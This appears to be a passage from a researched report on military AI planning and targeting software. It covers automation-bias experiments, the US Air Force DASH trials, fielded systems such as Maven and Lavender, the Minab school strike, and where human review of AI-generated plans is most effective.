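Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a suitable sample because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and there was no reason to expect such personnel to do it differently from the public. Kahn and Horowitz later ran the same task with military cadets and did find a difference.

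### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets invited from the US Military Academy at West Point completed the aircraft task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the visible features against a guide.

When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The intervals don't overlap. This is direct evidence that at least one group of future officers follows bad machine advice less often than similar civilians do, although it rests on only 20 cases in which a cadet followed wrong advice.

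The reason for the difference is much less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain it, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. In their analysis, neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians, and a five-round practice score adjusts for that only roughly. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, by which time many more people had used AI tools.

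The experiment found no difference in algorithm aversion between the two groups, recording it in about 45% of trials in each. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, apparently even people whose answer was already right.

Several features of the task make it easier than reviewing a plan. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the river commander sees the software's plan first and may anchor on it. Participants also had a guide to check against, but the commander has no such guide to show that the ferry carries villagers. In the nine-country survey, people switched more often in the harder rounds. The experiment couldn't test errors of omission, which were the main failing of the briefs in *MA-Bench*. Neither aircraft experiment used advice from a language model, which can supply fluent reasons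 for a wrong answer.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, come closer to real planning. At each two-week event in Las Vegas, companies and a military software team build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. A later event, called MASH, linked several tools together. The table gives the Air Force's figures.

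| Trial | What the software did | Speed and volume | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Identified possible actions against a target or other object | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Recommendations in under ten seconds; 30 times as many options | Errors on par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
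| DASH 3, September 2025 | Wrote courses of action | Under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Did all three jobs in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one participant | Analysis still under way in July 2026 |

To make the comparison in DASH 1, the Air Force had US and Canadian battle managers work through a scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Because the run with the tools came second, some of the improvement could have come from practice. Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, also wrote the official accounts of the other trials.

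In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, software produced solutions faster than people could review them. According to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent only ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours, so in practice people would have to rely on the software's ranking and look at the top few.

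Henley reported that the machine's solutions were about as accurate as those people produced. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of its plans weren't completely viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The faults were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also noted the contrast between Claude's measured view and the enthusiasm of the press release. Both descriptions can be accurate, since people make mistakes too, but a hurried reviewer is most likely to miss subtle faults.

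Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the most striking figures, 97% and 48%, from DASH 3, a coalition trial with American, Canadian and British operators. The Air Force itself evaluated the plans. The published accounts don't explain what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", or whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software.

Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the narrative parts so that its software could use them. None of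 the tools was ready for operational use.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. A fairer comparison would include the average tool or the best human crew. Still, a gap of 49 percentage points is large, and these caveats are unlikely to explain all of it. On problems like these, well-prepared software probably writes better plans than stressed people working outside their specialty.

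None of that measures how well people review the software's plans. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that working with them increased her trust in the system. Her trust may have been justified, but the published results don't show how often operators found what was wrong or missing in such outputs.

### Faster, better and better checked

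Reports on planning software often conflate three claims: that people plan faster with it, that the resulting plans are better, and that people catch more of the bad ones. A trial can find faster planning and better plans even when people catch fewer of the bad ones.

Suppose 30% of one tool's plans are bad and its wary reviewers catch 80% of those. A better tool produces only 3% bad plans, but its reviewers have come to trust it and catch just 20%. The share of all plans that are bad and still go ahead is

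older tool: 30% × 20% = 6%
better tool: 3% × 80% = 2.4%

The better tool is safer per plan even though its reviewers have become much worse at catching bad plans. But if the older tool handled 10 plans an hour and the better one handles 50, the number of bad plans that go ahead each hour doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. These numbers are invented. An armed force would need the detection rate to do the same calculation for a real system, and that rate is not in any of the DASH accounts.

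The same gap affects a widely advertised result for Thunderforge, the planning programme for senior headquarters. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a claim that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The claim comes from a promotion for an e-book by Scale AI, the programme's main contractor, and credits the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization", so it is best treated as the vendor's claim. The saving is believable and much more modest than the DASH figures. However, the promotion doesn't give the number of teams or identify who graded their work, and an equal average grade could hide a serious omission that nobody noticed.

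### Do aids to review help?

Designers have proposed several ways to make reviewers more careful. The best evidence for most of them comes from civilian experiments with small, separate decisions.

Explanations can make people more confident without helping them tell good advice from bad. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that software in DASH 2 often gave reasons for its rankings, and that this made battle managers more confident in their decisions. The article doesn't report whether the reasons helped anyone spot a bad ranking. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation is probably more useful when it points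 to something the reviewer can check, such as the map sheet that marks the dairy as a depot.

Confidence scores have a similar problem. The cadets at West Point changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the teammate had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it hadn't. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and it is reasonable to trust a tested system more. But the researchers had randomly set whether the advice was correct, so the label nearly doubled the advice's influence without indicating whether it was right. A real score helps only if it is accurate in the conditions at hand, and the truck classifier might be very confident about an old army truck with a family inside.

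A forced delay gives people time to think, but they may not use it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs meant to discourage people from quickly accepting an AI's suggestions. The 199 participants made choices about nutrition. Some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to decide for themselves before seeing it. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but the main comparison combined all three, so it is weak evidence for delay alone. Participants also liked these designs least, which matters in a headquarters where people can switch off features that annoy them.

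Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin reported in 2024 that people who always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation followed less bad advice but also rejected more good advice. An armed force might accept that trade-off for strike recommendations, since failing to hit an enemy truck usually matters less than shelling a civilian ferry. The trade-off would be harder to accept for AI warnings that civilians are present, because people might reject more of the correct ones.

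The most promising aids are therefore those that make a reviewer do some independent work. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues also favours designs that promote critical engagement and independent verification. At the ferry, an officer could mark the people visible in the drone film before seeing the software's labels. Nobody has shown in these experiments that officers would keep up such a routine through 48 hours of constant replanning.

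### Review across several stages

None of these experiments or trials measures how well people review a plan as it passes through linked stages. MASH came closest. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that each simulation chained three tools from different companies. One tool identified what might need action, another matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and the last wrote courses of action. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, says operators looked for limitations in the software's logic and gave feedback to developers sitting behind them. She reports greater speed, and more and better plans in the second week, but doesn't say whether an operator at the end of the chain caught a mistake made at the start.

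An experiment that measured this would use serving staff officers and legal advisers with a chain of tools like the one in MASH. The organisers would plant faults at known stages, such as a lost limit on fire near a clinic, a good option missing from the list, or a revised plan that quietly adds a target area. Perhaps 5% of plans should contain a fault, because people who expect one every time will look harder than they would in a war. The organisers would also count how many sound plans the reviewers rejected. They could assign teams at random to four arrangements:

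1. One officer reviews the finished plan.
2. An officer reviews the output at every handoff and can see the earlier approvals.
3. An officer reviews the output at every handoff without seeing the earlier approvals.
4. The same number of officers review the finished plan together, with the same total time.

The fourth arrangement would show whether any benefit comes from spreading people along the chain or only from having more of them. The organisers should also record which faults each officer misses, since a second officer adds little if they miss the same faults as the first.

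Such an experiment would need about 150 planted faults in each arrangement to distinguish reliably between catching 60% of faults and catching 75%. At a fault rate of 5%, that means 3,000 plans per arrangement, and more to allow for differences between teams. The organisers could plant faults more often to save time, but would then have to test whether this made the reviewers unusually alert.

The Air Force already has much of the equipment needed to test how well people check machine-made plans. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes software that assessed each run in real time at the latest DASH event, with and without the vendors' tools. The organisers would mainly need to add planted faults and record who caught them.

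## What have armed forces fielded, and what has happened in use?

Armed forces already use software like the DASH tools in war. How much control people keep depends first on which handoffs are automatic. No public account shows any of the best-known programmes going from a commander's intent to an attack without a human decision, although several automate large parts of that process.

### The American programmes

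The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Taken literally, that phrase describes a complete planning pipeline.

The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced Agent Network in June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

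On this description, everything up to the list of options can pass automatically. The assurance covers only selecting and striking, so it doesn't rule out agents filtering reports, interpreting them and deciding which options to offer. The department's claim that commanders remain in charge of every decision can't be literally true, because software that scans more material than anyone could read has to decide what the commander never sees. It is also unclear how much of the system was working in June, since the department described it as AI "at operational scale" but promised testing throughout its development and fielding.

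Agent Network builds on work by the data company Palantir, which also makes the Maven Smart System, the best established of these programmes. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data in one interface, then proposes targets and recommends weapons. The group, which campaigns against armed drones, also cites a Military Times report that Maven drafts a legal justification for each strike. A legal adviser who starts from that draft is checking a justification that the software wrote, probably against evidence that the same software assembled.

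Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how planners can prepare strikes in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping. Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One (2026). So the automatic handoffs seem to run from sensor data to a possible target, and then to a suggested weapon. A person then has to decide whether to act on the suggestion.

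The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, announced Thunderforge in March 2025 for the headquarters responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Scale AI leads the programme, using language models supplied through Microsoft and simulation support from Lattice, a software platform made by Anduril. AI agents help staff write plans and test them in war games, and Scale AI has said that people will oversee the agents. Thunderforge resembles the planning half of the river pipeline, but its results go to headquarters staff instead of an artillery battery.

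Lattice itself can operate much closer to execution. It combines data from many sensors into one picture and can send tasks to drones and other machines. On the US border with Mexico, where Anduril's surveillance towers use it, a radar contact can automatically turn a camera towards the object. The software then classifies what the camera sees and alerts a border agent. These handoffs are automatic, but the chain ends with a person and involves no weapon.

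Lattice is used in both planning and execution, which makes the two technically easier to connect, but this isn't evidence that anyone has connected a Thunderforge plan to a weapon. Customers may also use the same software under very different rules, with some requiring approval for every task and others only for certain tasks.

### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is building a broader system, the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors, the people or systems that decide, and weapons across all the armed services. According to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, the government committed to a first usable version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. RUSI judges that the foundations are strong but finds gaps in putting the plans into practice, and recommends testing the connections at a realistic scale.

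General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the defence review that proposed the web, told a parliamentary committee in July 2026 that it would help rank targets and allocate them to weapons. He said AI would manage the data, "supervised by clever people". The web could also send a target to a cyber unit instead of an artillery battery.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, reported on slides about the web that contained the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". The Ministry of Defence, however, has said it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, and it repeats the government's 2022 wording, "context-appropriate human involvement". Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls this policy so vague that nobody can tell how it will work.

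The slogan and the policy could both be accurate. "Autonomous by default" might mean only that a drone's pictures reach headquarters without anyone forwarding them, which few people would object to. It might also mean that a target passes to a weapon unless something prompts a person to step in. At the river, the commander would then hear about the ferry only if someone had listed new target areas as an exception. Writing the list of exceptions is a kind of human involvement, so the ministry's policy doesn't clearly rule out the second arrangement.

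The ministry has also given 26 companies contracts under a framework for software to support the "Decide" part of the British Army's targeting. The contracts show where the ministry wants more automation, but they don't show that software will make the decisions.

| Programme | What software can pass along automatically | Where a person acts, on public descriptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Sensor data to possible targets and suggested weapons | Selecting targets and approving strikes | In use in war |
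| Agent Network | Intelligence to options for commanders | Selecting and striking targets | Announced in June 2026, with testing to continue |
| Thunderforge | Planning data to draft plans and war-game results | Choosing and revising plans | Announced in March 2025 for senior headquarters |
| Lattice | Sensor data to a shared picture, and tasks to machines | Depends on the customer and the use | In use, including on the US border |
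| Digital Targeting Web | Sensor data to ranked targets and matched weapons, as planned | "Context-appropriate" involvement, not yet specified publicly | First version due in 2026 and the web in 2027 |

### How a school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Maven was in use during the campaign, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Minab is therefore the best-documented case of a disastrous strike in which such software played a part, though much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

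Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported at least 175 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In March, the chair of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran put the number at more than 168 (UN News, 2026). The local prosecutor and Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* both put it at 156, and Amnesty's count includes more than 120 children. In September, the UN mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children.

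The error began years before anyone used Maven to plan the war. The school building was once part of a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Defense One reported that, according to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times. Satellite pictures showed brightly painted walls and sports facilities.

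An American analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but that tool wasn't linked to the official database from which the military develops targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the Los Angeles Times's account, adds that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

The old classification was still in place when planners prepared for war. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026). Semafor points out that human reviewers had little reason to doubt the old label unless they compared current satellite images with older ones. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear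 whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

Bloomberg's September investigation drew on people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that military records still labelled the site an IRGC facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment to staff cuts and to decisions that changed the team's role.

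Officials told Bloomberg that the command also had more than a thousand potential targets needing reassessment and approval, and that the work took days, when it had taken weeks or months before earlier wars. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that bypassing these warnings contributed directly to the strike. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

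The final approval is the least clear step. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that one person familiar with the strike said the building was on record as a factory and was an approved target. A second person knew of an arms depot target in the same area and wasn't sure whether the missiles had gone astray or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. A third recalled some initial confusion about why the building was on the list. Nobody has publicly named the person who approved the target or described what that person saw.

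According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the UN mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that the United States had deliberately targeted the building. That seems compatible with the account of the old database, since planners can deliberately target a building while being wrong about what it is.

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. This standard of proof is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction. News reports on the mission's findings quote different crimes. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Anzalone and Shalev, 2026) quotes an "indiscriminate attack", whereas EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Amnesty argued that US forces had failed to take feasible precautions.

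The US government has said much less. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the strike "correlated" with an American attack. By late September the military had not formally accepted responsibility. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

### AI's part in the strike

If Bloomberg's account is correct, Maven recommended the school site. The account doesn't show that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he had no published findings to support this.

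Semafor's sources blame people, not AI, and much of the evidence supports them. People kept the wrong label in the database, left the 2019 note where planners wouldn't find it, and bypassed the warnings. A staff working with paper maps could have copied the same error, much as American officers did before the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999.

But people made some of those choices while relying on the software. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that some expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, and that users often understand such tools differently from what the contracts specify. An officer who thinks Maven has checked the age of the intelligence will reasonably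 spend less time checking it, and at Minab that assumption seems to have been false.

Maven's speed may also have mattered. Bloomberg reported that preparing a list of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Defense One argues that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate each step. That is plausible, but preparing a list faster doesn't by itself leave less time to check it. A commander can give the hours saved to the analysts who check the sites, or use them to approve more targets.

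The deadline at Minab also looks largely induced, in the sense that Amoroso and colleagues use. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and the target was a building, which could not move. If each of 1,000 targets needed one hour of an analyst's time, 25 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in five days. The one-hour figure is an assumption, and analysts with the right skills may have been scarce, but the calculation suggests that checking every site properly depended more on staffing and priorities than on what was physically possible.

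Planners could have left doubtful buildings for the second day even if surprise was valuable or some targets had to be attacked at a particular moment.

The Pentagon's inquiry could settle several questions that remain open:

- Would the school have been on the first day's list without Maven's recommendation?
- Did the approving officer see the age of the intelligence, or any of the warnings?
- Who decided to bypass the warnings, and did that decision cover one target or many?
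- How long did anyone spend on this site, and did that person look at a recent image?

The first question matters most for judging AI's causal role, and it may be the hardest to answer. If planners would have struck every listed IRGC site anyway, Maven mostly passed along an old error. If they could strike only some of those sites and followed Maven's ranking, its recommendation may have led to the strike.

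The inquiry may leave some of this unresolved even after it is published. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had been with a military command for months, and that leaders had delayed ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. A week later, the Pentagon still had not announced a release date.

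### Added checks after Minab

Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts determine whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Central Command also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

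These changes are well suited to the error. A program that searched for the school's name or compared old and new images might have flagged the mistake, and it could check a thousand sites equally thoroughly. The added checks also bring the software closer to what some officers had wrongly assumed it already did.

Maven's new flags don't clearly fix the problem that CNN's sources described. If the platform already had warnings about old intelligence and officials bypassed them, they could bypass better warnings too. In the office experiments by Sun and colleagues, a plain stop label worked far better than a note that approval was missing. What a planner has to do when a flag appears therefore matters at least as much as the flag's accuracy.

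Maven also can't correct the military's official databases. If it detects that a naval building has become a school, someone still has to enter the correction in the official record. The 2019 note failed at this step. A flag in Maven might save the building today but leave the wrong label in place for later planners, who may use a different tool.

Automatic checks may also miss the same things as the recommendation they are checking. The school was easy to find because it had a website and painted walls. A family sheltering in a disused army store would leave no such signs, and two programs using the same satellite images could both miss them. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence will lead to deadly errors.

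Even a much better process would make mistakes at this scale. Drone Wars UK points out that with 1,000 targets in a day, a 1% failure rate could mean ten incidents of civilian harm. The rate is hypothetical, but the example gives a good reason to judge a system by its number of bad strikes as well as its failure rate.

### Lavender in Gaza

In Gaza, software reportedly helped to choose people as targets, rather than places as at Minab. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said that it used surveillance data to score how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

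The officers said that a manual check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90% of the time, and that the army then approved the system for wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Another system reportedly alerted operators when a marked man entered his family home, and the army often bombed him there.

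If one officer had spent 20 seconds on every marked person, the work would have taken

37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours

or about 26 eight-hour days. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people would have been there by mistake. A check that mainly confirms a target's sex would have caught few of them, since most of the wrongly marked men were presumably still men. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

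The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

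The two accounts conflict over what the software did and how carefully people checked it. Outsiders can't inspect the system, and six anonymous officers may not have seen how every unit worked. Still, the officers described the routine in detail, and a rule that analysts must verify each target doesn't show how long they spent doing so. The army could support its denial with figures for how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected.

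Both the officers and the army said a person was involved between the listing of a name and the bombing, and neither described a system that passed names automatically to aircraft. The officers said this person added almost nothing, while the army said the person examined each case.

### Early Maven use in Syria and Somalia

Project Maven began as an effort to recognise people and vehicles in drone video, and American forces began using its algorithms in the wars in Iraq and Syria in December 2017. According to Airwars, the military first said publicly in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, that the algorithms had helped to find targets for particular strikes.

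One earlier attack shows how a detection can shape a decision that a person formally makes. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, recounts from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He later said that they were farm workers going home from an olive press.

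The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people then mistook for a threat. The commander was in the loop and gave the order, but might have had no decision to make without the detection. A vehicle that suddenly appears on a screen during a raid also probably looks more suspicious than the same vehicle would on an ordinary night.

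Shabibi writes mainly about Somalia, where Maven also arrived in December 2017, at a base that US special forces used. In an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, he reports that civilian harm increased after the software was introduced and that he found no evidence the software reduced it. This challenges the common promise that AI will make strikes more precise. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time, so new tools may have faced fewer restraints there.

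It is much harder to say that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes that year and 63 in 2019. Even if the average harm per strike had stayed the same, the additional strikes would have raised total harm by 80%. The choice of targets, the kinds of weapons and the quality of local reporting may also have changed.

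The number of strikes that used Maven also remains classified. Analysts can compare the periods before and after December 2017, but they can't compare strikes that used the software with similar ones that didn't. Maven could have made individual strikes safer while commanders ordered more of them for other reasons, or it could have helped commanders order more strikes by finding more targets. In the second case, it would have contributed to the increase even if it made each strike slightly more accurate. A list of which strikes used Maven, with the military's damage assessments, would let researchers begin to distinguish between these possibilities.

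### How much a human approval proves

Everything that went wrong at Minab and Barisha, and what the officers described in Gaza, could happen with formal human approval. A government can truthfully say that a person made the final decision in either a careful strike or a disastrous one, so the statement does little to distinguish them. It still has some value because it identifies someone who may have to answer for the result.

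Minab is an especially difficult case for anyone who relies on final approval, because the conditions were fairly favourable. The target was a building that hadn't moved, and the evidence against striking it was on public websites. Policy required a person to select the target. This matches level 2 on the five-level scale of human control, which is treated as acceptable by default. The river commander who approves two days of unknown traffic has a much harder task.

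The officer who approved the strike at Minab may have had the authority to refuse it but no reason to. Article 36's demand for information addresses this problem better than the usual talk of keeping a human in the loop. A person can't meaningfully approve the destruction of a naval facility if nobody has told them the building is a school. Adding another approver who saw the same database entry would probably have made no difference.

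These cases show that human approval can fail even when people follow the policy of making the final choice themselves, but they don't show that it usually fails. The public hears about strikes that went wrong and almost never about a bad target that an officer removed from the list. Reviewers may have saved many other schools on the same day.

The Pentagon could test that reply by publishing records it presumably already has, showing how many of the thousand or so targets reviewers removed before the first day, and why. If they removed 150, human review was catching bad targets, and missing the school was a terrible failure. If they removed two, either the list was excellent or hardly anyone was checking it, and re-examining a random 50 of the approved targets would help to tell which.

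## Where should people review a plan, and what makes a review count?

At Minab, Pentagon policy required a person to select the target, but that person had little chance of catching a mistake that had been in a database for years. An armed force that builds a planning pipeline can put review points elsewhere, or in several places, and decide what each reviewer sees.

### What can a reviewer still change?

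The river pipeline has five places for a review. An early reviewer can usually change more, while a late one has fresher information.

| Review of | What the reviewer can still change | Evidence the reviewer needs | What waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intent as the software has read it | Almost everything, including the goal | The commander's sentence beside the goal, limits and scoring rule that the software made from it | Some minutes before anything moves |
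| The plan | The method and the area | Several courses of action, the rejected ones, and the assumptions behind the predicted results | A later start and less time for units to prepare |
| The task assignments | Which unit does what, where and with which weapon | The approved plan beside each task, the no-strike list and local knowledge | Usually a delay for one unit |
| Each engagement | Whether to attack this target now | Current pictures, the reason for the identification, and who else is nearby | Seconds or minutes, and possibly the target |
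| A change during execution | Whether the new version replaces the old one | Both versions side by side, and the event that prompted the change | Little if the force can safely hold, a lot if it can't |

Reviewing the intent for 20 minutes takes only 0.7% of a 48-hour operation. But the review is easy to do badly, because the screen will probably show something close to the commander's own words. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023), a position paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, makes it a first requirement that the software's objective function, the formula it uses to score results, be consistent with what the people and the machine are jointly trying to achieve. The commander therefore needs to see, in plain language, what earns points. The scoring in Corbett's simulator, for example, rewarded soldiers just for moving closer to the enemy.

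The commander can also test the software's interpretation against a few invented events, such as the reinforcements arriving after 30 hours or the supplies moving to the ferry. These two tests would have exposed the worst faults in the river plan before anyone fired a shell.

The plan review is the last point at which a commander can still choose to block the road with felled trees, provided the commander can see options that the software ranked too low to display. An officer reviewing an engagement can spare a particular lorry, but it is too late to choose the trees. Annett and Giordano argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time someone is asked to approve a strike, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little to decide. Engagement review is therefore not enough on its own, but it is still needed because nobody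 at an earlier stage could have seen the family in the cab of an old army truck.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, describe a trade-off between prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, and real-time control, which they exercise during it. Prior control leaves time to deliberate but relies on poorer information. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using real-time control for late adjustments.

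A change during execution can reopen any of the other four reviews. Sending a drone round a hill alters a task, while making the ferry landing a target area alters the plan and arguably the intent. A sensible rule is to send each change back to whoever approved what it alters. Otherwise, a lieutenant may approve a new plan just because the request appeared on their screen.

### Options, drafts and automatic output

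A brigade doesn't need to review everything equally closely. Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, offer a useful way to sort the work, although their subject is fictional campaigns for teaching officers. They studied how experts at US Army University write these campaigns and divided the job into blocks of information, such as each side's objectives, the positions of units over time, and the sections of the written order. After working out which blocks depend on which, they gave each block one of three grades:

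- Options, marked purple: the software suggests possibilities and a person chooses, because the block needs subjective or creative judgement.
- A draft for approval, marked orange: the software produces a candidate and an expert approves or corrects it.
- Fully automatic, marked green: the software writes the block alone, usually by reformatting earlier blocks or putting them into standard military language.

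The grades don't depend only on difficulty. Unit positions over time are orange, and an expert can easily check them. The order's movement and manoeuvre section is green, even though Hans and colleagues consider it one of the hardest of the automatable sections. They built proof-of-concept software for both blocks using GPT-4o.

In the river example, reading the intent and choosing a plan would be purple, assigning tasks orange, and formatting the orders green. But the green grade assumes the earlier blocks are accurate, and a mistake in a training scenario only spoils an exercise. In a live pipeline, rewording can also lose conditions, so a green stage should copy limits as fixed fields and let the model write only the text around them. An attack doesn't fit the green grade, because nobody can correct it afterwards.

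### What makes a review effective?

In part two of "Losing the Loop", Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as the sustained ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override system outputs". People can have this ability at the point of decision or through authority over the system's design. The four verbs are a good start, but because of the "and/or", the definition read literally would cover an officer who can only allow plans. They do add that involvement must be active, informed and sustained, and they specify what this requires at five levels of autonomy.

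| Level | What the software does | Engagement required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations | People interpret and validate the outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | People question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set parameters | Structured intervention points and enforced review cycles |
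| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within a defined set of missions | Ethical constraints and accountability built into the system |
| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Institutional control, validation before deployment, and limits in doctrine |

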